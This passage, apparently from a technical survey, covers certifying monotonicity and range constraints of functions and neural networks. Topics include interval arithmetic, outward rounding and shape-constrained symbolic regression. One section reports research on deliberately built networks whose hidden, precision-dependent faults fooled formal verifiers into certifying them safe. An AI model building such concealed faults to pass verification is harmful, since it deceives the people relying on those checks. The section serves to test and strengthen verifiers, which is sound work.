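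The solver counts a fall in the estimate as a violation only if it is at least some small ε, so a proof rules out only falls of that size or larger. The solver can also run out of time. The algorithm as Vidot prints it has no branch for this, so taken literally it would count an unfinished search for violations as a proof. A sound version has to record such cases as undecided.

### What a partial certificate is worth

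Vidot argues that a network which breaks a rule in known parts of its input domain may still be usable, because aviation safety rules apply to the whole system. A monitor could check whether the current input lies in a proved region and, if not, switch to a simpler function that engineers have certified by conventional means. The lookup is fast, and the computationally heavy proof happens only once, before flight.

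For a range constraint, this works directly, because the result for each certified box holds regardless of the others. Monotonicity is harder because it concerns pairs of inputs. If a program certifies that the slope is nonnegative on [0, 0.5] and [0.75, 1] but not in between, it has not shown that f(0.9) is at least f(0.4). It can still bound how far the output falls across the gap by multiplying the gap's width by the size of the most negative slope allowed there. With a gap of 0.01 and a lower bound of −0.3 on the slope, the output falls by at most 0.003.

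The braking-distance figures are also based on pairs. A rate of 1.61% means that, on average, about 174 of the 10,800 pairs violate the constraint for a given setting of the other inputs, enough to involve all 225 brake states if the violations are spread evenly. In that case, a monitor that switched to the backup for every state in a suspect pair might use the backup most of the time, but it would rarely have to if the violations were concentrated in a few states.

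The 1.61% is not the chance of a wrong estimate in service either, because the partition gives every pair of brake states equal weight, although an aircraft with four normal brakes is far more common than one with four burst ones. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Vidot proposes adding up how far the estimate falls across each violated region, which would distinguish networks with small errors from those with large ones.

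## Rounding errors, software errors and what a certificate must state

The proofs so far have assumed exact arithmetic, but most programs use double precision. This format keeps 53 binary digits of a number (about 16 decimal digits), and by default the processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. If a program rounds the ends of an interval this way, the interval may no longer contain the whole image.

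Rounding can make a computed interval exclude a true value. In the running example, f(x, y) = x³/3 − x²/2 + xy, the first term at x = 1 is 1/3, which has no finite binary expansion. The nearest double-precision number is too small by about 1.85 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the computed interval for x³/3 excludes the true value at x = 1.

Rounding can also cause much larger errors. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 instead of 1. A program that relied on this result would wrongly certify that the quantity is at most 0.

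### Rounding outwards

The remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. Almost all processors can do this, because the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic includes both rounding directions. In the last example, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ gives [0, 2], which contains the correct answer, 1.

The bounds of the input box should also be rounded outwards. The double-precision number nearest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so a program that reads in the box [0.1, 1] without rounding outwards leaves out the inputs between 0.1 and that number. Thresholds should be rounded in the direction that makes the constraint stricter.

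Outward rounding is harder to apply to functions such as exp and tanh than to basic arithmetic. IEEE 754 specifies exactly what each basic operation must return, but system libraries compute these functions with varying accuracy, so moving an endpoint to the next floating-point number may not be enough to enclose the true value.

### Two lower bounds of exactly zero

The three-box proof in the previous section has no margin for rounding error, because the lower bound on the slope x² − x + y is exactly 0 for x in [0, 0.5] and for x in [0.5, 0.75]. The proof still works with true outward rounding, since double precision can store every number in the calculation exactly and nothing needs rounding.

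Changing the rounding direction is slow on some processors, and many programming languages give no access to it. Some interval libraries therefore round to the nearest number and then move each end outwards to the next storable number. This is sound for basic arithmetic, but it also widens results that were exact. On [0, 0.5], the lower end of x² − x becomes −0.5 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of −0.5. Adding 0.5 leaves about −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the same happens on [0.5, 0.75]. Both boxes are now undecided, although the true slope is never below 0.25.

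The easiest fix is to keep splitting, which a branch-and-bound program does automatically. Halving each of the two boxes raises every lower bound to at least 0.0625, far larger than any rounding error here. The proof then uses five boxes instead of three. Completing the square also works, since it gives a lower bound of about 0.25 on the whole domain.

Exact fractions avoid rounding, but each multiplication can double the number of digits, so long calculations become slow. Another option is to allow a tiny tolerance and prove, for example, only that the slope is at least −10⁻¹⁵.

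If the constraint has no margin, for example when y can go down to exactly 0.25, splitting does not help. The derivative argument from the previous section helps, but it also gives a bound of exactly 0, so it needs true outward rounding or exact fractions.

### Standards and libraries

The IEEE 1788 standard, adopted in 2015, defines what interval operations should return and attaches a label, called a decoration, to each result. As an earlier section described, √x on [−1, 4] can return [0, 2] with no sign that part of the input was invalid. Under the standard, that result carries a label meaning that the function is not guaranteed to be defined throughout the interval. Another label means that the function was defined and continuous there, which a monotonicity proof also requires.

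INTLAB, a MATLAB toolbox by Siegfried Rump, switches the processor's rounding direction and then runs ordinary fast matrix routines, so it suits calculations with large matrices. Arb, a library by Fredrik Johansson that is now part of FLINT, works to any chosen precision and gives guaranteed bounds for functions such as exp and tanh. It stores each number as a midpoint and an error radius.

The midpoint-radius format works best for narrow intervals. For x in [0, 0.5], or 0.25 ± 0.25, the usual product rule puts x² in 0.0625 ± 0.1875, which is [−0.125, 0.25]. The lower bound on the slope then falls to −0.125, even in exact arithmetic.

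Many fast network verifiers run on PyTorch, a machine learning library that does not let users choose the rounding direction. Unless such a verifier adds its own allowance for rounding, its bounds are not guaranteed to enclose the true output range. It is worth checking whether each tool and version does this.

### Verifiers that certified false claims

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden faults. Zombori and others had designed one of these networks in earlier work to trigger numerical errors inside the verifier. The network was unsafe on all 100 test images, but MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly each certified it as safe on at least some of them. Five other configurations gave the right answer.

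According to Szász and colleagues, only verifiers that use some form of optimisation are vulnerable to this network. MIPVerify, for example, uses mixed-integer linear programming, and these solvers usually accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly. The braking-distance study in the previous section used the same kind of solver. Such methods are often called exact, which refers to how they formulate the problem rather than to their arithmetic.

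### The deployed network is a different function

Even a correct proof about a network with real-number arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds and whose result can depend on the order of operations. Adding 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ from left to right is exact, so outward rounding gives an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. A device that computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 rounds away each 1 and returns 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

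Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. An interval computed with outward rounding always contains the real-number result. It also contains the deployed program's result if that program uses the same precision and the same fixed order of operations. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, as is common on graphics processors, the interval may not contain the deployed program's result.

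To show how much rounding can matter, researchers built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on the numerical precision or the order of operations. These networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and only 0.11% in others. One of them switched behaviour when the same graphics processor handled ten images at a time instead of one. Every verifier tested missed the fault in at least two of the networks. The researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the results don't suggest that ordinary networks change this drastically. The results matter most when the user doesn't trust the model's supplier.

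For an ordinary function, a positive lower bound on the slope limits how far rounding can break monotonicity. Suppose the deployed output is always within e of the true output, and the true slope in x is at least s > 0. If x rises by d, the true output rises by at least s · d, and the two rounding errors can reduce that rise by at most 2e. The deployed output therefore cannot fall when d is at least 2e/s. In the running example, s is 0.25 and double precision keeps e below 10⁻¹⁵, so the deployed output can fall only between inputs less than 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, where it may well do so.

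This argument needs a guaranteed value of e. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations run on someone else's hardware, sets a tolerance for each operation by combining guaranteed rounding bounds with measured errors. Only the guaranteed bounds could serve in a proof, because measured errors, like test points, don't cover untested inputs.

Proving a property of the rounded network directly is harder still. Wurm cites a result that verification in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for some kinds of specification, so it is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP and probably harder.

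### A machine-checked proof of the interval rules

Software can also contain programming errors. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses these with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Its system, TorchLean, represents a network as a graph in which each node is one operation, and uses the same graph to run the network and to bound its outputs.

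Their main interval theorem is a machine-checked version of the inclusion theorem for graphs that use only supported operations. It is one link in a longer chain:

| Link | Status in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Every node's value lies in its computed interval | Proved for supported operations |
| Single-precision interval endpoints, rounded outwards, enclose the real result | Proved for individual operations |
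| The graph computes the same function as the program it came from | Proved for a restricted class of programs |
| Bounds supplied by an outside solver | Rechecked in Lean |
| Bounds on functions such as tanh supplied by Arb | Assumed |
| The actual hardware follows the model of single-precision arithmetic | Assumed |

The interval theorem covers outputs and intermediate values, so it applies directly to range constraints. A separate theorem shows that backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, gives the correct derivative at a single point, provided the function has no kink there. TorchLean can also bound first and second derivatives over a region for some smooth networks, but neither theorem covers those bounds. A user who wanted a machine-checked monotonicity certificate would need a proof that does, for example by writing the derivative as a graph of supported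 operations so that the interval theorem applies to it.

The explicit model of single-precision arithmetic is also slow. One step in designing a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean. For a set of 30 standard verification problems, George and colleagues therefore used ordinary double precision, which Lean's proof checker cannot analyze. TorchLean's linear bounds proved 6 of the 30 properties and its interval bounds proved none. These results depend on the assumption that rounding did not affect them.

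### Outward rounding in a statistical model

*Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* (Jensen, 2026) uses outward rounding inside a fitting method. Gaussian process regression returns a probability distribution over curves instead of a single curve. Jensen restricts this distribution to curves that satisfy a shape constraint at every point of an interval.

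For monotonicity, the method writes each curve as g + γh, where h is a fixed function with a positive slope throughout the interval and γ is a random number. The curve never falls exactly when

γ ≥ τ, where τ is the largest value of −g′(x)/h′(x) on the interval.

A program that underestimated τ would admit curves that fall somewhere. Jensen therefore turns the search for the maximum into finding the roots of a polynomial, isolates every root with exact fractions, and encloses the values there and at the ends of the interval with outward-rounded arithmetic. The program uses the upper end of the enclosure of τ as its threshold. This is a pessimistic check, so it may exclude a few valid curves. If the enclosure is at most δ wide, the resulting change in any probability is at most

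δ / (s · √(2π) · P),

where s is the standard deviation of γ given the rest of the curve, and P is the probability that an unconstrained curve satisfies the constraint. The rarer the constraint, the smaller δ must be.

One application estimates mercury concentrations near an Italian geothermal power station from 221 laser measurements. The concentration is proportional to the slope of the fitted curve, so a falling curve would mean a negative concentration. At about 503 metres, the average estimate was −42 nanograms per cubic metre without the constraint that the curve must not fall, and 12 with it.

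The guarantee treats the coefficients passed to the threshold calculation as exact. It doesn't cover rounding errors from the earlier step that computes the Gaussian distribution, or the random error of sampling from the result. If the program can't make the enclosure narrow enough, it reports a failure, because silently discarding such curves would add an unrequested restriction.

### What to write down

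A certificate is useful to other people only if they can tell what it proves. It should specify the exact function, including any rescaling of inputs and outputs. George and colleagues point out that software can change a network when exporting it to another format, for example by treating the edges of an image differently. A certificate for the changed network "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

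The running example changes in this way if a program stores 1/3 in double precision, because the coefficient of x² in the exact slope becomes 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ instead of 1. The lower bound on [0.5, 0.75] is then about −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the three-box proof fails for this function even in exact arithmetic. The five-box proof still works.

The certificate should state the box, the inequality and any tolerance. It should also describe the arithmetic and software, including version numbers, the precision, the rounding method and any compiler setting that reorders operations. If part of the domain is undecided, the certificate should give its share by volume, because the share of boxes depends on how the program split the domain. It should record counterexamples with all their digits, and interval arithmetic can confirm them. For example, if a slope must be at least zero, the program computes an interval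 containing the slope at the counterexample, and an upper bound below zero proves the violation.

It also helps to list the certified boxes. Another program can then recompute the bound on each box and check that together they cover the domain, without repeating or trusting the search that found them. For the claim that f increases in x, a complete certificate looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
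| Function | f(x, y) = x³/3 − x²/2 + xy with exact coefficients and no preprocessing |
| Box | x in [0, 1], y in [0.5, 1], endpoints included |
| Inequality | ∂f/∂x = x² − x + y ≥ 0, with no tolerance |
| Arithmetic and software | Exact fractions, by hand; for x in [a, b], the lower bound is a² − b + 1/2 |
| Certified boxes, as ranges of x | [0, 1/4], [1/4, 1/2], [1/2, 5/8], [5/8, 3/4], [3/4, 1] |
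| Lower bounds, in the same order | 1/4, 1/16, 1/8, 9/64, 1/16 |
| Undecided share | 0% |
| Counterexamples | None |
| Deployed version | Not certified; in double precision, the output may fall by up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ as x rises |

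## Using the check inside symbolic regression

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, usually relies on genetic programming. Crossover and mutation produce new formulas, and selection guides the search toward better ones. In tournament selection, the program draws a few formulas at random, often five, and the one with the lowest error becomes a parent of the next generation. A run may try half a million formulas.

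The program runs the interval check on each formula's output and constrained derivatives, then computes the error only for formulas that pass. There are too many candidates to determine whether each one that doesn't pass violates a constraint or is only undecided, so the program needs one rule for both cases.

### Giving uncertified formulas the worst score

Kronberger and colleagues tried two such rules. The simpler one gives every uncertified formula the worst possible score, which ranks it level with a constant. They measure error as the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target, so a formula that always predicts the average scores 1, or 100%. Their program also rescales each formula to fit the training data as well as possible, so no formula should score worse than that on this data.

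They used this rule with two versions of tree-based genetic programming. Both allow formulas of any structure with up to 50 operations, inputs and constants in total. The second also adjusts the constants of each new formula with up to ten steps of least-squares fitting.

The other rule keeps two populations. Certified formulas compete for the lowest error, and uncertified ones compete for the smallest violations. Mutating a formula from either population can produce a member of the other, so a formula that narrowly fails the check can still have certified descendants. Kronberger and colleagues used this rule with the restricted formulas described earlier, which are sums of a few terms, each a simple function of a product of powers.

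The experiments tested all three algorithms on 19 known formulas from physics and engineering, with 100 training points each. Each formula had an exact version and a slightly noisy one. The other four of the 42 cases were real problems: static friction, dynamic friction, the stress in hot aluminium under compression, and data on almost 400 car models. Every algorithm ran 30 times on each case, with and without constraints.

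Afterwards, they evaluated the final formulas and their derivatives at a million random points. When the search didn't use the constraints, no algorithm satisfied them in every run. The successes came mainly on easy problems where the search had rediscovered the original formula, and even slight noise made violations more likely. When the search used the constraints, all three algorithms satisfied them in most runs.

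However, the constrained formulas usually predicted less accurately. Plain tree-based search had a lower median test error without constraints in 27 of the 42 cases, the version that adjusts constants in 32, and the restricted form in 19. The table shows the median test errors on the real problems, first without constraints and then with them.

| Problem | Trees | Trees, constants adjusted | Restricted form | Constrained polynomials |
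|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 7.2% → 10.0% | 5.4% → 7.8% | 4.5% → 11.8% | 1.8% |
| Dynamic friction | 8.3% → 12.5% | 7.7% → 16.3% | 4.4% → 35.9% | 8.1% |
| Aluminium stress | 8.4% → 34.1% | 4.7% → 26.0% | invalid → 68.2% | 19.5% |
| Cars | 75.2% → 76.9% | 76.2% → 77.7% | 75.1% → 76.6% | 73.8% |

Run time rose about fivefold for the trees, because the program had to build and bound the derivatives of every candidate. It roughly doubled for the restricted form, whose derivatives follow a fixed pattern.

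### Polynomials that satisfy the constraints

The last column of the table comes from a different method, shape-constrained polynomial regression, which fits only the coefficients of a polynomial of a chosen degree. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is at least 1 everywhere. To make the polynomial increase in an input, the method requires the derivative to have a similar form, adapted to the box. The resulting optimisation problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one and one run is enough.

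Across all the problems, these polynomials predicted significantly better than the three constrained searches, but they can be too long to read as physical laws. A polynomial of degree d in n inputs can have up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms, which is 1,287 for five inputs and degree eight. Some of the problems needed that degree.

The ranking also depends on tuning. Later in 2021, Haider and colleagues tuned the settings of the evolutionary searches and changed how they chose the polynomials' degree. The evolutionary searches then did better on average.

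### Why the predictions got worse

Kronberger and colleagues did not determine why the errors were higher. They suggested that loose bounds might reject good formulas, that the search might converge more slowly, or that the population might lose diversity too quickly.

The constraints themselves could also conflict with the data. The static friction results are evidence against this, because a constrained polynomial reached an error of 1.8%, lower than any unconstrained method. The aluminium results are less clear, because an unconstrained automated machine learning system reached 0.15% and every constrained method had a much higher error.

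One of the physics problems shows how loose bounds can reject the right answer. The target is the relativistic energy of a moving body,

E = mc²/√(1 − v²/c²).

In the version that Haider and colleagues used, m lies in [1, 5], v in [1, 2] and, artificially, c in [3, 20]. One constraint is that E must increase with c, which is true, since the slope never falls below about 4.8. With A = 1 − v²/c², the slope is

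2mc/√A − (mv²/c)/A^(3/2).

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 6.0 for the first term and an upper bound of 16.1 for the second, so the lower bound on their difference is about −10. This bound is too low because the calculation uses m = 1 in the first term and m = 5 in the second. A program that factors out m gets a lower bound of about 2.8 and accepts the formula.

Haider and colleagues still report a median error of 0.00% on this problem for constrained searches on noise-free data. The searches may not have found the law, though, because the simpler formula mc² passes the check easily and, after rescaling, has an error well under 0.01%. Loose bounds do little harm when, as here, a good substitute exists.

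The search may also converge more slowly. If one formula in twenty passes the check, a tournament of five includes a certified formula only about 23% of the time. In the other tournaments, all five scores are equal, so the winner is arbitrary. Once certified formulas spread, most of them descend from the few that passed early, which reduces diversity.

The version that adjusts constants has another handicap because its fitting step ignores the constraints. Fitting can change the constants in a formula that satisfies the constraints to values that fit the data better but violate them. The check runs after fitting and gives any such formula the worst score. This may be why the constraints hurt this version in more cases.

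### Penalties in place of rejection

Haider and colleagues replaced rejection with a penalty equal to how far the enclosure extends beyond the allowed interval. The slope of the running example must be at least 0 and its enclosure is [−0.5, 2], so the penalty is 0.5. Rewriting the same slope by completing the square reduces the penalty to 0. The penalty therefore measures the looseness of the bounds as well as any real violation, but the search can still use it to identify formulas that are close to passing.

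They treated each penalty as a separate objective alongside the error, and used two algorithms, NSGA-II and MOEA/D. NSGA-II favours formulas that no other formula in the population beats on one objective without doing worse on another. MOEA/D splits the task into many single-objective problems, each weighting the objectives differently.

They ran these algorithms on 13 physics problems, with noise variance up to 100% of the target's variance. The table shows the share of final formulas that broke at least one constraint when checked at 100,000 random points.

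| Noise | Trees, no constraints | Trees, rejection | Trees, rejection, constants adjusted | NSGA-II, penalties | MOEA/D, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 63.0% | 0% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 85.0% | 0% | 7.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 93.6% | 0% | 12.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Penalties thus enforced the constraints almost as reliably as rejection did. Haider and colleagues also concluded that constraints improve predictions when the data are noisy. The best result with constraints beat the best result without them on 12 of the 13 problems at 10% noise, compared with 2 at no noise.

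That comparison favours the constrained side, which had five methods against three without constraints. One of the five, NSGA-II, ran only with constraints, so some of the gain may come from the algorithm rather than the constraints. A fairer test compares the reported median errors of plain tree-based search with and without constraints.

| Noise | Best constrained method wins | Plain tree search wins with constraints |
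|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| 10% | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 30% | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| 100% | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 |

On this evidence, imposing constraints by rejection makes predictions worse when the data are clean and makes little difference when they are noisy. Haider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best methods with and without constraints, or between penalties and rejection. In the journal version, *Shape-constrained multi-objective genetic programming for symbolic regression* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2023), NSGA-II again ranks first when noise is high.

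Every constraint adds an objective, and with many objectives few formulas are clearly better than others. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* tested NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II designed for many objectives. Over ten runs per problem, NSGA-III was faster on all nine problems reported and had a slightly lower median error on each, though the differences in error were not significant. On the relativistic energy problem, its median run took 1,647 seconds, compared with 2,825 for NSGA-II.

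In *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023) found a sharper contrast between penalties and rejection. They looked for equations that describe how much gas sticks to a surface at a given pressure. The amount had to be zero at zero pressure, start with a finite slope, and never fall as pressure rises. They checked these constraints with computer algebra instead of interval arithmetic.

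Fox and colleagues found that rejecting every formula that broke a rule severely hindered their search, because it removed the intermediate steps between one good formula and the next. Multiplying the error by a penalty for each broken rule worked better. On one set of nitrogen measurements, their genetic search found the accepted equation only when it used penalties. The checks made the search take about ten times as much computation. They warn that constraints can also hinder the search when they fit the data poorly. The accepted equation for one of their four data sets breaks the rule about rising pressure.

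A fixed penalty may be too strong early in the search or too weak later. In *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression*, Haider, Bachinger and colleagues (2025) raise the weight on violations gradually, so that the search can explore widely at first and concentrate on valid formulas later. They also try several ways of keeping the population diverse, so that the search does not stall before it finds an acceptable formula.

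### A peak that must be in exactly the right place

Some failures come from the way the user states the constraint. In a second experiment in 2021, Haider and colleagues trained on the middle of the input range and tested on its edges. One target had a single peak, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.5. The constraints required the output to increase with x₁ when x₁ was below 1 and decrease with x₁ when it was above 1. A similar pair of constraints applied to x₂.

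At 10% noise, all four evolutionary methods with constraints had the same median error, 265.25%, while the best method without constraints had 15.19%. The four algorithms very likely ended with the same formula, since their errors match to two decimals. That formula was presumably a constant, which satisfies all these slope constraints.

This is probably because the two constraints on x₁ fix the peak at exactly 1. A formula with its peak at 1.001 violates them because its output still rises between 1 and 1.001, and a random search almost never finds the exact value of a constant. Polynomial regression, whose solver can impose such a condition directly, reached 14.46% under the same constraints.

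Another target in the experiment had its turning point at zero, where any formula built from x² or x⁴ turns without a fitted constant. On noise-free data for this target, constraints reduced the error of plain tree search from 47% to 4%. For a turning point anywhere else, the user should leave a gap around it or allow a small tolerance. With a peak at 1, for example, the user could constrain the slope only below 0.9 and above 1.1.

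### Sampling during the search

In a 2022 comparison, Haider and colleagues checked constraints with either interval bounds or sampled points. Sampling gave better predictions outside the range of the training data, while intervals did better when noise was high. Sampling may extrapolate better because it misses tiny violations, such as a peak a thousandth out of place. Under heavy noise, the stricter interval check may leave the search less freedom to fit the noise.

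Sampling also makes it easier to take constraints into account while fitting a formula's constants. Martinek, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Shape Constraints in Symbolic Regression Using Penalized Least Squares*, first fit the constants in the ordinary way. If the error comes close to the noise level, they continue with up to ten more steps that minimise the error plus

Σ max(0, violation at point i)².

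This addresses a fitting step that ignores the constraints. In tests with three known formulas, it did significantly better in some cases than using the violations only for selection, and never significantly worse. Constraints helped most when data were scarce. The method checks constraints only at sampled points, with just five per constraint for one target, so it can guide the search but can't prove that a constraint holds over the whole domain. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) had earlier represented constraints by sample points in a similar way.

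### Counterexamples from a solver

*Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints* (Błądek and Krawiec, 2019) uses a logical solver that can prove that a formula satisfies a constraint or find an input where it doesn't. When a formula passes all the current tests, the solver looks for such a counterexample. If it finds one, the search adds it to the tests for later formulas. The correct output for a counterexample isn't known, so the new test only checks whether a formula satisfies the constraint at that input.

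The task was to recover the law of gravity and the formulas for two and three resistors in parallel from 3, 5 or 10 noisy measurements. The constraints included symmetry, since swapping two resistors doesn't change their combined resistance. At the looser of two error tolerances, plain genetic programming fit the data and satisfied the constraints in 2% to 5% of runs. The counterexample method succeeded in about 17%, and a variant that also used each constraint as a test during selection succeeded in about 27%.

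About half of the successful gravity formulas always returned zero. They counted as successful because zero is symmetric and never negative, and its error fell below the threshold. The counterexample method stopped returning such formulas when the constraints required the force to increase strictly with mass. With interval bounds, requiring a minimum slope would have the same effect.

The solver avoids the dependency problem but limits which operations a formula can use. Błądek and Krawiec allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, because such solvers don't fully support functions like sine and exp. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* adds that each query takes a lot of computation and that the solver can wrongly report either that a constraint holds or that it is violated.

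The larger follow-up by Błądek and Krawiec (2023), *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*, used 300 training points per problem. The version that did best on constraints met all of them in 42% of runs on average, but its test error was significantly higher than that of the most accurate version. The solver took between about 10% and 90% of the run time, depending on the version.

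Two standard methods that did not use the constraints satisfied a larger share of them on average than the solver-guided search did. The test set contained 34 symmetry and range constraints, which the standard methods often met anyway, and only 12 monotonicity and equality constraints, on which the solver-guided search did better.

### Building the constraint into the search

A program can also avoid creating invalid formulas in the first place. *DiscoverDCP* (2025) searches for convex formulas and checks each mutation against a set of composition rules, such as the rule that exp of a convex function is convex. A formula that passes is convex for all inputs, so the user doesn't need to choose a box. But such rules also reject some convex formulas. For example, they reject (2x)² − x², which equals 3x² and is convex, because they don't allow subtracting one convex function from another.

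*Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) describes a search over partly written programs in which an interval can stand for an unknown constant. The search splits these intervals as it proceeds. Symbolic regression could use the same idea to bound a whole family of formulas at once. For example, the slope of kx is negative for every k in [−5, −1], so a search for increasing formulas could discard this family without fitting k.

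### When to reject and when to penalise

Rejecting formulas that fail the check is reasonable when many new formulas pass, which may happen late in a search or when their form is restricted. Rejection also suits formulas with undefined operations, since there is no useful way to measure the size of a possible division by zero. If few formulas pass, penalties are better because they distinguish small violations from large ones. The share that passes is easy to monitor, so a program can start with penalties and switch to rejection once that share is high enough.

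Under either rule, the program should keep a list of its most accurate uncertified formulas. Splitting the box for every candidate would take too much computation, but the program can do it for a few formulas at the end of the search. Checking one formula on 1,000 boxes takes about 0.2% as many interval evaluations as checking half a million formulas on one box each. Some formulas that looked invalid during the search may turn out to be valid.

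The final formula has to be checked again even if it passed during the search. In the study by Haider and colleagues, one version of the program rejected every formula that failed its check, yet up to 12.2% of its final formulas broke a constraint because the program rescaled them after the check. Rescaling can reverse the sign of a slope or move the output out of its permitted range. Adjusting the constants, simplifying the formula or rounding its coefficients for publication can also invalidate the earlier result.

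The program should therefore make all these changes first and then certify the exact formula that people will use, splitting the box where necessary. If the most accurate formula on the list fails, the program can check the next one.

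## Training neural networks so that the check succeeds

Symbolic regression can discard a formula that fails the check and try another, but retraining a neural network after each failure takes too long. An ordinarily trained network is also unlikely to pass, because its training loss measures errors at data points and does nothing to keep the enclosures narrow. Over a whole input domain, many ReLU gates are uncertain. When all of them are uncertain, a network with one hidden layer cannot pass if any unit has a negative product of weights, as an earlier section showed. Training usually starts from random weights of both signs, so about half of these products are negative at first.

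A developer who knows the requirement before training can penalise violations and retrain until a verifier accepts the network. The developer can also include the interval enclosure in the training loss, or choose an architecture that always satisfies the requirement.

### Penalise, verify and retrain

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with a penalty on negative slopes and then used an exact solver to look for any that remained. Their training loss was

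ordinary loss + λ · average of Σⱼ max(0, −∂f/∂xⱼ)².

The sum covers the inputs that should have an increasing effect on the output. The average is over 1,024 random points in the box, redrawn at every training step. Whenever a network failed the check, λ was multiplied by ten and the network was trained again.

With this penalty, the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero, so the paper adds a small margin b. Its printed formula, max(b, −slope)², is constant for every slope above −b, so it would not push small negative slopes upwards, whereas max(0, b − slope)² would.

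The check uses mixed-integer linear programming. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), the slope in input j is Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼzᵢ, where zᵢ is the gate of unit i. The solver looks for the input and the gates that make this sum smallest. Two inequalities tie each gate to the input:

- wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ
- wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ)

Here [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the interval bound on the unit's input over the box. The first inequality forces the gate to be 1 when that input is positive, and the second forces it to be 0 when the input is negative. At zero the inequalities allow either value, so the check also covers the kink.

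The two-unit network from earlier sections is f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic put its slope in [−1, 2] because it allowed the first gate to be closed while the second was open. The inequalities exclude that combination, since z₁ = 0 requires x ≤ −0.5 and z₂ = 1 requires x ≥ 0. The smallest slope among the other combinations is 0, so the network passes. A solver typically begins by letting the gates take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. Here that gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the solver must then fix individual gates at 0 or 1. In general, it can stop once its lower bound reaches zero.

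### A network that looks monotonic

An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the penalty is not enough by itself. They trained a network on COMPAS, the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The predicted risk should rise with four of the 13 inputs, which count earlier offences. For one person in the data, the predicted risk rose with each count when the others stayed fixed, but lowering several counts at once also raised it.

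A formula with two inputs can behave the same way. On the unit square, 3 − 2x − 2y + 3xy equals 1 + x along the edge y = 1 and 1 + y along the edge x = 1, so a plot along either edge shows the output rising, as it should. But the output is 3 at (0, 0) and only 2 at (1, 1). The slope in x is 3y − 2, which is negative whenever y is below 2/3. Neither plot shows the output falling as x rises, because the first keeps y at 1 and the second keeps x fixed.

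### Deeper networks and the results

With several hidden layers, the slope contains products of gates, one from each layer. Making the problem linear requires a new variable for each product, so three hidden layers of 20 units need 20³ = 8,000 new variables. Liu and colleagues considered this too many for the solvers of the time.

They instead divided the network into pairs of layers and checked each pair separately, using interval bounds to find the box of inputs that each pair receives. If every pair is increasing, so is the whole network. But a network can be increasing even if its pairs are not, since negating a number twice gives an increasing function made of two decreasing ones. They therefore applied the penalty to each pair during training, so that the network would tend to pass the pair-by-pair check. They also exempted half the units at the end of each pair and cut those units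 off from the constrained inputs, to leave the other inputs free.

The table compares the share of correct predictions on COMPAS and on a set of about half a million loans. The loan task was to predict defaults, with constraints on five of the 28 inputs. All the methods produce monotonic models. Deep lattice networks are built from interpolated look-up tables like those in the first section.

| Method | COMPAS | Loans |
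|---|---|---|
| Penalty and solver | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Boosted decision trees | 68.5% | 63.7% |

The penalised networks did best by small margins and had fewer parameters than the lattice networks. The comparison doesn't include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

The check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for a pair of layers with 100 units in the first. It also certified networks that simpler tests would reject, including one in which 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output had a negative product of weights.

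A developer could replace the solver in this loop with a more recent verifier, because Wurm shows that a program for checking whether a network's output stays within an interval can also decide monotonicity without modification.

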